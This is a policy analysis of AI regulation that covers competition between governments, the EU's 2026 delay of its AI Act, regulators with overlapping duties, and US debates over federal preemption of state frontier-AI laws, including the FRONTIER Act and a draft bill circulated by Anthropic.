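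*Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (2024) looks at internet traffic instead of output. It finds that a certain kind of failed web request became less common during the block and interprets this as a sign that Italians had lost access. But it dates the block to 27 March, several days too early, which is a serious problem because the comparison depends on timing.

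In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator announced an order against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot had just become popular worldwide. DeepSeek had told the regulator that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. OpenAI, by contrast, had accepted the regulator's authority under the same privacy law and changed its service.

Blocking DeepSeek's app doesn't stop people from using its models, because the company publishes their weights. A deployer in Milan can download a model and run it on its own computers, and the regulator then has to deal with the deployer. Deployers can also undo what a producer did to satisfy its own government. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model retrained to answer questions censored in China. Retraining could also remove a safety measure.

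Western companies have left China as well. Lancieri and colleagues cite Google and Meta, which they say pulled out to avoid complying with censorship laws. Google is the better example because it chose to close its Chinese search engine in 2010, whereas China had blocked Facebook in 2009.

An AI company's home government can also force it to withdraw models. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull its widely available Fable model and a restricted version of Mythos in 2026. GovAI concludes that American security policy may now limit European access to the most advanced AI more than European regulation does.

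### Pressure to change the rule

A company can also use a delay to bargain. CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect American companies of holding back products to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman regards the Siri AI delay as an attempt to put pressure on the Commission. In October, Gurman expected the delay to last at least about five more months.

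This suspicion is hard to test, because a company would delay its product and blame the law whether it was being cautious or bargaining. It also affects the GovAI figures, which rely on public sources for the cause of each delay. A company has more reason to announce that a regulator delayed its product than that the product wasn't ready.

Some companies help write the rules, by drafting bills for legislators or proposing voluntary agreements. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly pitched the White House accord of September 2026 at a state dinner and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but didn't sign the accord, although both had signed the EU's code in full. Meta had rejected that code. A company's support for one set of safety commitments is therefore a poor guide to whether it will accept another, particularly if it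 wrote one of them.

American companies have also tried to reduce the number of rules they face. AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable* describes a federal framework recommending that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Trade groups whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI praised the framework. By then Congress had twice declined to override state AI laws, removing the provision from a budget bill and then from the annual defence bill.

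## Do governments weaken AI rules to attract or keep firms?

Governments sometimes weaken rules to attract or keep firms, but researchers studying other industries have mostly found this less often than the theory suggests. In AI, the main test so far is the EU's decision in 2026 to delay and cut back its AI Act. Late technical standards explain the delay better than competition for AI companies does, and lobbying probably explains some of the cuts. Even without such competition, governments may set too few safety rules for AI models, because much of the benefit goes to people in other countries.

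### When competition between governments does no harm

The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that local governments can compete much as shops do. Each town offers its own mix of taxes and services, and people move to the town whose mix they like best. Rules may therefore differ from place to place simply because people want different things.

Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab applied similar reasoning to pollution in 1988. In their model, many small regions compete for investment, and a stricter pollution limit drives some of it away, which lowers local wages. The residents who lose wages also breathe the air, so a government that serves them has reason to weigh the lost wages against the cleaner air. Suppose a limit would cost a town's workers €3 million a year and prevent €5 million worth of illness. The town gains by adopting it whatever its neighbours do, but would be right to reject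 it if it prevented only €2 million worth of illness.

The legal scholar Richard Revesz drew on this work in 1992 to challenge the case for US federal pollution standards. He added that a federal minimum doesn't stop states from competing, because they can cut taxes or weaken other protections instead. Peter Swire responded to such critiques by arguing that competition between the states would probably fail in significant ways if the federal government repealed its minimum environmental standards.

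The optimistic case assumes that the harm stays inside the region, that no single firm matters too much, and that the government acts for its residents and has a good way to raise money. Oates and Schwab showed that a government that relies on taxing capital allows too much pollution, because every extra factory also brings in revenue. At least two of these assumptions fail for AI. People can misuse a model against victims anywhere, and a government that hopes to host a leading producer has only a handful to choose from.

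### Undercutting and its opposite

In a race to the bottom, governments set lower standards than they otherwise would, in order to attract or keep firms. Governments can also do the opposite and raise standards to keep firms out. *Noncooperative Equilibria in Regional Environmental Policies When Plant Locations are Endogenous* (Markusen, Morey and Olewiler, 1995) models a polluting firm that can run a plant in each of two regions, supply both from one plant or shut down. In the model, whether the regions compete to attract the firm or to keep it out depends on how much residents mind the pollution.

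Suppose a plant is worth 10 to the region that hosts it, before counting pollution, and 3 to the other region, which imports the goods. The host can charge the firm for polluting, and the firm can afford to pay up to 8.

If the pollution does harm worth 4, hosting the plant is worth 6 plus the charge on the firm. Both regions want the plant, so each keeps lowering its charge to undercut the other. They stop when hosting is no better than importing, at which point the winning region pays the firm 3 to come.

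If the pollution does harm worth 20, a region wants the plant only if the firm pays a charge above 13, which the firm can't afford. Each region raises its charge to push the plant onto the other, and the firm shuts down. Markusen and colleagues call this case "Not in my backyard". If one region had hosted the plant for a charge of 8, it would have lost 2 and its neighbour would have gained 3, so the neighbour could have compensated it for accepting the plant.

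Noisy data centres could set off this second kind of competition, but a dangerous model probably wouldn't, because a country that drives the model's producer abroad is still exposed to what the model can do.

### What bank regulators do

Economists have studied competing safety regulators in banking. Capital requirements set how much of a bank's lending its owners must fund with their own money, which absorbs losses if borrowers don't repay. *Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) finds that separate regulators set these requirements too low when their banking markets are closely linked.

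*The Cross-border Effects of Bank Capital Regulation* (Bahaj and Malherbe, 2021) models two countries with one bank each. Both banks lend in both countries under their home country's rule. A regulator that lowers its capital requirement makes lending cheaper for its own bank, which then takes customers from the foreign bank in both markets. Each regulator therefore has a reason to undercut the other if it cares about its own bank's profits.

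One regulator for both countries would end the undercutting, but it may have to apply the same standard everywhere. A simplified example shows when a single regulator is still worthwhile. Suppose one country would choose a standard of 8 on its own and the other would choose 9. A country loses x²/2 when its standard is x points from the one it prefers, and gains e for every point by which the other raises its standard. The best common standard for the two together is then 8.5 + e.

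| Gain from a point of the other's standard (e) | Best common standard | Change for the laxer country | Change for the stricter country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.75 | −0.34 | +0.16 |
| 1 | 9.5 | −0.63 | +1.38 |
| 3 | 11.5 | +1.38 | +7.38 |

Joining up raises the two countries' total welfare only if e is above 0.5, half the gap between their preferred standards. The laxer country agrees without compensation only if e is above about 2.1. *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia, 2001), which presents an earlier version of the bank model, shows the same pattern. The benefits of a central regulator grow as markets become more connected, and the drawbacks shrink as countries become more alike.

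Dell'Ariccia and Marquez also find that all members will prefer a union only if its standard is higher than the strictest member's own. In the example, the laxer country would block a common standard below the other country's 9. At 8.8, for instance, it would have to exceed the 8 it prefers, and it would get less protection from the other country's lowered standard. With more than two countries, close links between markets can also prevent some of them from forming a partial union, without which a wider one may never follow.

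Governments have a motive to weaken bank rules to win market share only if their banks follow home rules abroad. Under the reciprocity principle in the Basel III agreement on bank safety, a bank from any country follows the rule of the country where it makes the loan. Bahaj and Malherbe show that this removes the motive, although countries still compete for scarce bank capital.

The EU's AI Act resembles reciprocity because it covers models sold in the EU wherever the producer is based. Weakening the Act would save both Mistral and OpenAI money in Europe, so it would give European producers little advantage, except where fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller European firms.

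Bank regulators don't always undercut each other. Haufler and Maier (2017), in *Regulatory competition in capital standards with selection effects among banks*, note that several countries have set capital standards above the Basel III minimum. In their model, a strict standard shifts risks to foreign taxpayers and reduces the supply of credit. Governments in the model choose stricter standards when they act separately than when they act together.

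### What happened in other industries

American states are a useful test because federal law sets pollution rules and leaves much of the enforcement to the states. A state that wants to attract a factory can't lower the federal standard, but it can inspect less often and impose fewer fines.

Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied how states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste each year from 1985 to 2000. A state's enforcement changed with that of the states it competes with for investment, but not in the one-sided way that a race to the bottom requires. In such a race, states that are stricter than their rivals relax enforcement, while laxer states have no reason to tighten it. In a dissertation that also included a survey of state regulators, Konisky found that some states weakened enforcement in response to competition and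 others strengthened it.

Newer evidence is less reassuring. *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* (Konisky and Woods) examined 35 years of state enforcement in surface mining and air pollution and did find the one-sided pattern. In mining, the pattern was stronger during Republican presidencies. The longer period makes this the better test for those two fields, but the study leaves out water and hazardous waste.

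A study of a single policy can also miss part of the competition. Fredriksson, List and Millimet used state data from 1977 to 1994 and found that states respond to each other across different policies, as Revesz's argument would suggest. A state might answer a rival's weaker pollution rule with a tax cut, and a researcher who looked only at pollution rules would see no response.

There is little sign of a general race to the top. California led other states in regulating car emissions, but *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) found that it had at most a minor influence on what other states' industries spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994. Even its neighbours didn't appear to use it as a guide.

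In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate law and finance. They argue that a race requires firms to move in response to differences in regulation, and governments to set rules in order to influence those moves. They found that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. Usually, political pressures within each jurisdiction produce a patchwork of different rules, much as Tiebout would expect. When rules become more alike, the cause is more often deliberate harmonisation or imitation than a race. In *Antitrust Regulation*, Lamoreaux adds that the most often cited race, which New Jersey started in 1889 by offering companies attractive charters, was "to say the least, overstated".

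The survey came out before Konisky and Woods's study, so "rare" may now be slightly too strong for environmental rules. Their result also suggests looking at enforcement in AI, because a government under pressure may keep its statute but stop enforcing it, which is harder for outsiders to notice.

### The regulatory game in AI

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the contest between governments and technology companies as a sequence of moves. A government starts by regulating what happens inside its borders. Companies then comply, leave the market or engage in a form of regulatory arbitrage, moving the regulated activity abroad while still selling to the same customers. Google did this with Google Books by scanning the books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and then offering the service to Europeans as well.

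The government can accept this or extend its law to apply to what firms do abroad. After a US court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers American companies' data wherever they keep it.

When several governments set rules, a company can also reward a country for having lax ones. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, where technology companies brought well-paid jobs and exports. This encouraged Ireland to cut taxes and regulation further, while other EU countries bore much of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched Ireland's incentives. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are meant to control.

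In a summary of the same work, Lancieri and colleagues also claim that technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator. That is hard to reconcile with the regulator's record on AI, since it delayed Google's Bard, objected to Meta's training plans and took X to court over Grok.

Their global game has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | When it arises | Example | Effect on welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
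| Several local regimes | Adapting products is cheap, and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection | Potentially good |
| Harmonisation | Governments find their differences too costly to keep | Merger control | Mostly good |
| One jurisdiction's rule spreads | Companies need scale, and other governments don't object much | USB-C chargers | Good or bad |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Control of online content | Good or bad |

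For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation with occasional cooperation, probably within blocs of friendly countries. They think governments see AI as too important to national security to accept another country's rules. They also warn that companies could play governments off against each other in a race to the bottom. Their game sorts cases without using equations, so it can't show how likely each outcome is.

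The two conditions from Carruthers and Lamoreaux help test the warning. There is little evidence that AI firms move to escape rules. A producer that moves abroad must still follow the AI Act if it sells in the EU. Copyright may be an exception. It is unclear whether EU copyright law applies to training done elsewhere, which gives producers a reason to train their models outside the EU.

There is more evidence that governments write rules with AI companies in mind. In January 2025, President Trump issued an order rescinding several of the previous administration's AI safety measures. Lancieri and colleagues see the order as a signal to investors that the United States would regulate lightly. They also report that technology companies cited the innovation race when pressing California's governor to veto a 2024 bill on AI development. But California adopted SB 53 a year later, and New York then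 copied that law's test for frontier models, which looks more like imitation than an attempt to undercut California.

AI regulation can be weak even when governments aren't competing for firms. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models a regulator that receives its funding when people use AI, whether or not it enforces the rules. Enforcement only adds to its costs, so the regulator always does better by not enforcing, however severe the penalties for developers. This can change if the government rewards the regulator for catching unsafe developers, or if users avoid AI when its regulator has a bad reputation. Lax regulation alone is therefore poor evidence that governments are weakening rules to compete for firms.

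### Do strict rules cost a country its AI industry?

Many companies and politicians say that governments weaken AI rules to attract or keep firms. In *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, the trade group The App Association warns that capital and talent will leave the United States if it copies Europe's digital rules. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. OpenAI and Google have described AI policy as part of a global competition. A 2024 expert report for the president of the European Commission criticised the GDPR and the AI Act as too complex and restrictive.

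Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by giving up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri argues that it depends on three mistaken assumptions:

- A lead gained through deregulation will last. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
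- Rules slow innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that strict environmental standards helped to create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD.
- Getting ahead makes a country more secure. Abiri replies that deregulation also makes it easier for enemies to spread disinformation or build biological weapons, and in the long run for every country to lose control of its own systems.

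The point about short leads can support either side. If a rival is only two months behind, a rule that delays a country's producers by three months could make them lose first place. Abiri has to answer that first place isn't worth much, whereas most models of an AI race assume that it is.

*Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets*, a 2026 paper by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reports that Europe's share of the world's spending on high-tech research fell from 22% in 2003 to 18% in 2013, while the American share fell from 55% to 53%. The GDPR took effect only in 2018, so it can't have caused this decline. Bruegel also estimates that China's best models are about two months behind the American ones, although China regulates AI heavily.

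These figures show that Europe's weakness began before its digital rules, though the rules may still have an effect now. China is an imperfect comparison because it also keeps many foreign competitors out. From 2013 to 2024, private investors put $471 billion into AI in the United States, $119 billion in China and about $50 billion in the EU. This doesn't fit Abiri's claim that investment flows towards regulated markets, but it doesn't show that regulation drives investment away either. Bruegel points to energy prices and access to finance as larger obstacles. Industrial electricity in the EU cost more than twice as much as in China in 2024.

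This disagreement affects what a government can do alone. If lax rules bring a country lasting power, each government gains by deregulating even though all of them end up less safe, and only an agreement can stop them. If Abiri is right that lax rules don't bring such power, a government can keep its safety rules without waiting for others to do the same. But governments act on what they believe, so they can start a race to deregulate even if Abiri is right.

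### Why did the EU delay its AI Act?

The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, and they became law in July 2026. The largest change delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months for listed uses, such as hiring, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products.

The law also trimmed some duties permanently. According to the European Union's text, firms must support their staff in learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough. More small firms can use a simplified quality management system. AI in machinery moves almost entirely to the machinery rules, which must add equivalent safety requirements by August 2028. But lawmakers also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, alongside the ban on sexual images made without consent. According to Bruegel, the Commission wanted to stop requiring firms to register certain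 systems that the firms had judged not to be high-risk. Lawmakers kept this requirement in a simpler form.

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Perugini, in *Europe's regulatory double bind*, finds documented support for this. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver by April 2025. By June 2026, the Commission had not listed any of the resulting standards in the EU's official journal, a step that lets firms use a standard to show compliance. Most of the outside bodies that would assess products still lacked official approval, and certification can take nine to 24 months. A firm that needed a certificate by August 2026 might not have found an approved body to issue one.

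The changes fit this explanation. Lawmakers postponed the duties that depend most on missing standards but kept the duties for producers of general-purpose models, which already had a code of practice. If the EU had mainly wanted to please the leading AI companies, it would have had more reason to relax the general-purpose duties.

Unready standards don't explain the permanent cuts, though, since a firm can train its staff without a European technical standard. Industry lobbying is a likelier cause, as is a wish to spare small firms paperwork, which the law gives as a reason. Perugini cites a Reuters report that the Commission proposed the delay after large technology companies pushed back. Lancieri and colleagues add that European companies had already used the global AI race to make the original Act friendlier to them, and name Mistral as one that partly succeeded.

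The United States did press the EU over its digital rules, but the evidence that this changed the AI Act is weaker. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs to reform of those rules, but the report that Perugini cites is dated 24 November 2025, five days after the Reuters story about the delay. In April 2026 a senior American official blamed a different law, the Digital Markets Act, for "90 percent of issues" in cooperation with the EU on AI. The Commission kept enforcing that law and fined Google €890 million under it on 23 July. Trump announced a trade investigation the next day, too late to influence the changes to the AI Act, which the EU had already adopted. Earlier threats could still have made European politicians more willing to accept a delay, and private talks leave no public record. Perugini concludes that it's impossible to tell from public sources how much each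 cause mattered.

Little of this resembles a race to attract firms. The delay helps both American and European companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU, and none of them has to move there to benefit. The EU changed its rules partly out of fear for its competitiveness, and such fear can lead a government to weaken a law even if no firm would have left.

### Too few rules for models, even without a race

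An upstream floor also protects people in other countries where the producer sells the same model. A government that ignores those people may therefore set the floor too low, even if it isn't trying to undercut anyone.

In the earlier example of two equal markets, suppose the producer is based in A. Bystanders in each market gain 0.1 per unit of safety in the product sold there. The value to each country is the profit of its firms plus the gain to its bystanders.

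| Who chooses the upstream floor | Floor | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the producer chooses 0.5) | None | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| A alone | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| B alone | 1.06 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| A and B, to maximise their total | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

A stops at 0.8 because its own producer pays for the safety work while B gets much of the benefit. B has no producer to protect, so it raises the floor until A's producer is about to leave. That floor is close to the best one for the two countries together, but it leaves A 0.07 worse off than A's own choice would. A therefore has a reason to press B to relax its rule, even if it agrees with B about the danger. The United States, where most of the leading producers are based, is in a similar position towards the EU. A is also no better off under the best joint floor than with no rule, so it would want compensation before agreeing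 to it.

B can do this only if its market is large enough for the producer to want to stay and B can afford to test the model. Suppose proper testing costs €40 million a year and prevents €30 million of harm in each of three countries. No country would pay for it alone, although the three together would gain €50 million after paying for the testing.

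## What happens when several regulators govern the same firm?

Two regulators that govern the same company can demand too much of it where their aims conflict, and too little where each expects the other to act. If a national rule limits only a company's nationwide average, the company can offset a strict state rule by doing worse in other states. These problems bear on a dispute in the United States over whether a federal AI law should replace state laws or let states go further. As of December 2026, Congress hasn't settled it.

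### Two markets or two masters

In the two-market example, the San Francisco producer could leave market A and keep operating in B, but a company with two regulators in one market has to satisfy both or leave that market. In Europe, X answers to Ireland's privacy regulator for the data it uses to train Grok and to the Commission's AI Office for the safety of the model. If Congress passes a law on advanced models without overriding state laws, producers in California will answer to both state and federal officials.

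Little goes wrong if both regulators set a minimum for the same kind of safety. With minimums of 5 and 7, the product has to reach 7 and the lower minimum has no effect. Problems start when the regulators care about different things, or when they use fines, which add up.

Economists call this common agency, where several "principals", each with its own aims, try to influence one "agent". Suppose the Berlin company keeps patients' chats for 30 days, which suits its business best. A safety authority wants 50 days, so that inspectors can trace wrong doses, and a privacy authority wants 10. Moving d days away from 30 costs the company €500 × d² a year.

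The safety authority acts first and fines the company €20,000 a year for each day short of 50. The company moves to 50 days at a cost of €200,000 and pays no fine. The privacy authority then fines it €20,000 a year for each day above 10. Any change between 10 and 50 days now raises one fine by as much as it lowers the other, so the company returns to 30 days, the period it used before either authority existed, and pays €800,000 a year in fines. Each authority could still gain a few days by raising its fine, so both keep raising them until they reach the legal maximum or the company gives up. A single authority that weighed both aims equally would have left the period at 30 days and charged nothing.

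The opposite happens where the authorities' aims overlap, as with the safety testing that no single country would pay for. Suppose both authorities want the company's data to be secure. A second inspection each year would cost €40,000 and prevent €30,000 of harm in each authority's field. Neither authority would pay for it alone, although together they would gain €20,000.

In 1986 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston developed a general theory of common agency, in which several principals try to influence the same agent. The principals can't observe the agent's effort, so they reward results. Rival principals can still get the agent to take the best action, but only when a single merged principal could do so without paying extra because the effort is hidden. The agent in this theory can turn down a bad offer, whereas a company can turn down a regulator only by leaving the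 market, which is why the fines in the example can climb so high.

In 1996, David Martimort applied common agency to governments, modelling regulators who don't know a firm's costs. Suppose one regulator controls a data centre and another the power plant that supplies it. Each limits the size of its own project to reduce the profit the firm makes from its private knowledge, and ignores the loss this causes in the other's field. Both projects end up smaller than a single regulator would allow. If the two projects are substitutes, such as rival sites for one data centre, the firm can play the regulators off against each other and keep more profit. Martimort and Jean-Jacques Laffont later argued that a firm finds it harder to capture two regulators when each knows only part of its business, which is a reason to accept these drawbacks.

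### Fairness and privacy regulators in machine learning

In *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024) built SpecGame, an early formal model of several regulators governing one AI builder. The builder wants its AI model to be as accurate as possible. A fairness regulator limits how differently the AI model may treat groups of people, and a privacy regulator limits how much it may reveal about anyone in its training data. Each regulator fines the builder in proportion to how far the AI model exceeds that regulator's limit. Yaghini and colleagues simulated the game with small image classifiers, including some that guess a person's gender from a photograph.

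Without fines, the builder ended up breaking one of the limits in all four settings tested. When the builder chose its model before the regulators announced their limits, the model was 5 percentage points more accurate on average than when the regulators moved first, and it answered 5 percentage points more of the questions it received. The gap between groups was only 0.02 larger, but the privacy budget was 4.0 higher.

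The privacy budget, ε, limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any particular output. Apart from a small allowance, that probability can change by a factor of at most e^ε, so raising ε by 4 makes the guarantee about 55 times looser. Regulators therefore have good reason to state their limits before a company settles on a design.

A test of the fines gives the clearest sign that the two regulators interfere with each other. With both fines at a low rate of 1, many builders exceeded the fairness limit by about 6%. Tripling both fines ended the fairness violations but made the privacy violations worse, apparently because the builder sacrificed privacy to improve fairness. Raising the privacy fine alone to 4.5 then brought the builder within both limits. A tougher fairness regulator can thus worsen privacy violations even when the privacy regulator changes nothing.

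SpecGame can't show how much worse outcomes are without coordination, because the simulation keeps every player close to the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. This design excludes the kind of waste in the chat-record example. Yaghini and colleagues also found that the trade-offs differ between tasks, so fines that work for one classifier may not work for another.

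The closest later model went back to a single regulator. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024), many builders submit models to one regulator, which rejects any below a safety threshold. It then compares the rest in random pairs and gives the builder of the safer model in each pair a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval. In simulations, this raised compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with simpler schemes. Bornstein and colleagues rightly present the change from one builder to many as more realistic, but their model leaves out the second regulator, and in practice AI producers face both competitors and several regulators.

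### The same rule under different examiners

Regulators may apply the same rule differently. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues measured this in 2014 using state-chartered American banks. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting these banks on a fixed timetable and rate each one from 1 (best) to 5. Because the turns don't depend on a bank's condition, a consistent difference between federal and state ratings must come from the examiners.

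Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed this by upgrading more often. Under federal examiners, the same banks reported more bad loans, held more capital for their size and earned lower returns. Where state examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid their government aid.

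Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. They found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job there. This suggests that California, home to several leading AI producers, may enforce a shared rule more gently than a state that has only their customers.

But the effect also depends on how the regulators share authority. Bank examiners take turns, so a lenient one can undo a strict one's rating at the next visit. Under the main AI bill in Congress, the federal attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in could each sue a producer. A lenient state couldn't stop a stricter one from suing, so the toughest enforcer would have the most influence. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), a sponsor of the bill, calls this "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers".

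### How a strict state rule can leak away

A state rule can fail in a less obvious way when a national rule covers the same firms. In 2012, Lawrence Goulder, Mark Jacobsen and Arthur van Benthem studied a plan by 14 states to limit new cars' greenhouse gas emissions per mile. A national rule already limited the average fuel use of all the cars each company sold.

Suppose a carmaker sells half its cars in the strict states, and a national rule limits its average emissions to 300 grams per mile. The strict states then require 260. Selling cleaner cars there lowers the carmaker's national average to 280, so it can sell cars that emit 340 grams elsewhere and still meet the national limit. The strict states have made their own cars cleaner without reducing total emissions.

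In the simulation by Goulder and colleagues, such leakage offset 70–80% of the reductions from new cars in the strict states. It stayed below 100% partly because the national limit didn't constrain every carmaker. Nobody could test this prediction, because in 2009 the federal government agreed to tighten its own standard to match the states'.

This kind of leakage can happen only when a national rule limits an average or a total and a company can offset better performance in one place with worse performance in another. Both conditions could hold under some AI rules.

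| National rule | Stricter state rule | Could safety leak to other states? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots may give at most 2 wrong doses per 10,000 answers on average | At most 1 for the state's own residents | Yes, if the company can run extra checks in that state only |
| A cap on the industry's total computing power for making models more capable | A lower cap on such research within the state | Yes, other states' laboratories can use the unused allowance |
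| Every model must pass a safety test | A harder test for models sold in the state | No, and other states gain if they get the same model |
| Producers must protect model weights from theft | Stronger protection | No, unless the producer keeps a less secure copy elsewhere |
| Producers must publish frameworks and report incidents | More detail or shorter deadlines | No, though other states benefit only from what becomes public |

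In the first row, if the strict state has half the users, the company can let errors elsewhere rise to 3 per 10,000 and still average 2. The second row would matter if Congress adopted something like the common limit on research in Gan's race model. But current state laws on frontier models apply to each model or to a producer's procedures, not to averages, so stricter state rules of this type would add to national safety.

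### Overriding state laws without Congress

Preemption means that a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one. Since December 2025 the Trump administration has tried to preempt state AI laws without a new statute. An executive order that month set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, proposed a statement under which a law like Colorado's 2024 act would be preempted wherever it conflicted with federal rules.

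The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has replied each time that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration therefore has to persuade a judge or Congress.

Pressure may lead a state to weaken its law even without a court ruling, however. The Justice Department and the AI company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 act, and the state replaced it before any court had decided. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado had amended the act before, so the lawsuits probably weren't the only reason. But a state has more reason to soften a law if it must defend it in court and risk losing federal funding.

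### What the bills in Congress would replace

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of a broad AI law in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have overridden state laws for three years. In July they introduced the part on advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

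The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that states would lose the power to impose new substantive duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The restriction is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. States would keep their general laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for children and control over what state agencies buy.

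In return, the bill would impose more requirements on producers than California and New York do. Large producers would need an independent audit every year. The largest, those with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to assess their safety work continuously. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. For a producer with $20 billion in revenue, a violation lasting 100 days could cost $100 million, or 0.5% of revenue, compared with 0.005% for a first violation in New York.

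By mid-September no AI bill had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on their own bill, which people familiar with it called the only one with a chance before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). The Democrats won the November elections and will control both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). On 19 November Trahan called for changing the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would survive.

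### Floors and ceilings

Trahan's change would replace one kind of preemption with another. Floor preemption lets states set stricter rules than the federal law, while ceiling preemption doesn't. If the federal standard has a strictness of 6, California wants 8 and Texas wants 4, a federal floor gives California 8 and Texas 6, while a ceiling gives both 6. But under the floor, a producer that sells one model nationwide would probably build it to 8, so Texans would get California's standard too.

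Texans would live with a standard, and perhaps with higher prices, that they had no part in choosing, which is one of the better arguments for a federal ceiling. A ceiling also prevents contradictory demands like those over chat records. The trade group CCIA, whose members include large technology companies, argues for a single rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress will require audits and heavier fines only in exchange for a ceiling, the country may be safer with that bargain than with current state laws.

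Supporters of a floor worry more about what happens later if the danger grows. If a standard of 9 becomes necessary, a ceiling of 6 leaves every state waiting for Congress, which has been slow to act on AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* notes that the July bill still overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

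The cost of complying with several state laws also seems modest for frontier producers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same few duties in American and foreign laws on frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would remove the state laws on frontier models but keep those on deployers, which differ much more and make up the larger part of the patchwork that companies complain about.

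In Laufer and colleagues' game, a weak downstream floor can let a producer cut back on safety, and an upstream floor can prevent this. Under the bill, states could still set downstream floors, including weak ones, but only federal officials could set an upstream floor. The bill gives a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for producers' safety frameworks. If those requirements are weak, states could no longer add their own.

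Floor preemption can be hard to apply because someone must decide which law is stricter. One state might require a yearly audit by a licensed firm, and another a public summary of risks every three months. Neither is plainly more protective, and a court could take years to decide whether both survive preemption. Numerical rules are easier to compare. For example, a company that meets the shorter of two deadlines for reporting incidents meets both.

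The evidence so far favors a floor, which states can exceed, for rules about the safety of the model itself, because a stricter state rule doesn't push risky activity into other states and usually helps them. A ceiling, which states can't exceed, is easier to defend for forms and reporting procedures, where a second version adds cost but little safety.

### Who may stop a dangerous model?

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would displace mostly the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act, but the two differ on who can block a model.

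| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary, by an order that courts can review | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to |
| How long a block lasts | 45 days at first, then 90 days, renewable with new findings | The court decides |
| States' power to suspend a model on these grounds | The clause on exclusive powers covers only federal officials | None |
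| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence | Register and certify themselves |
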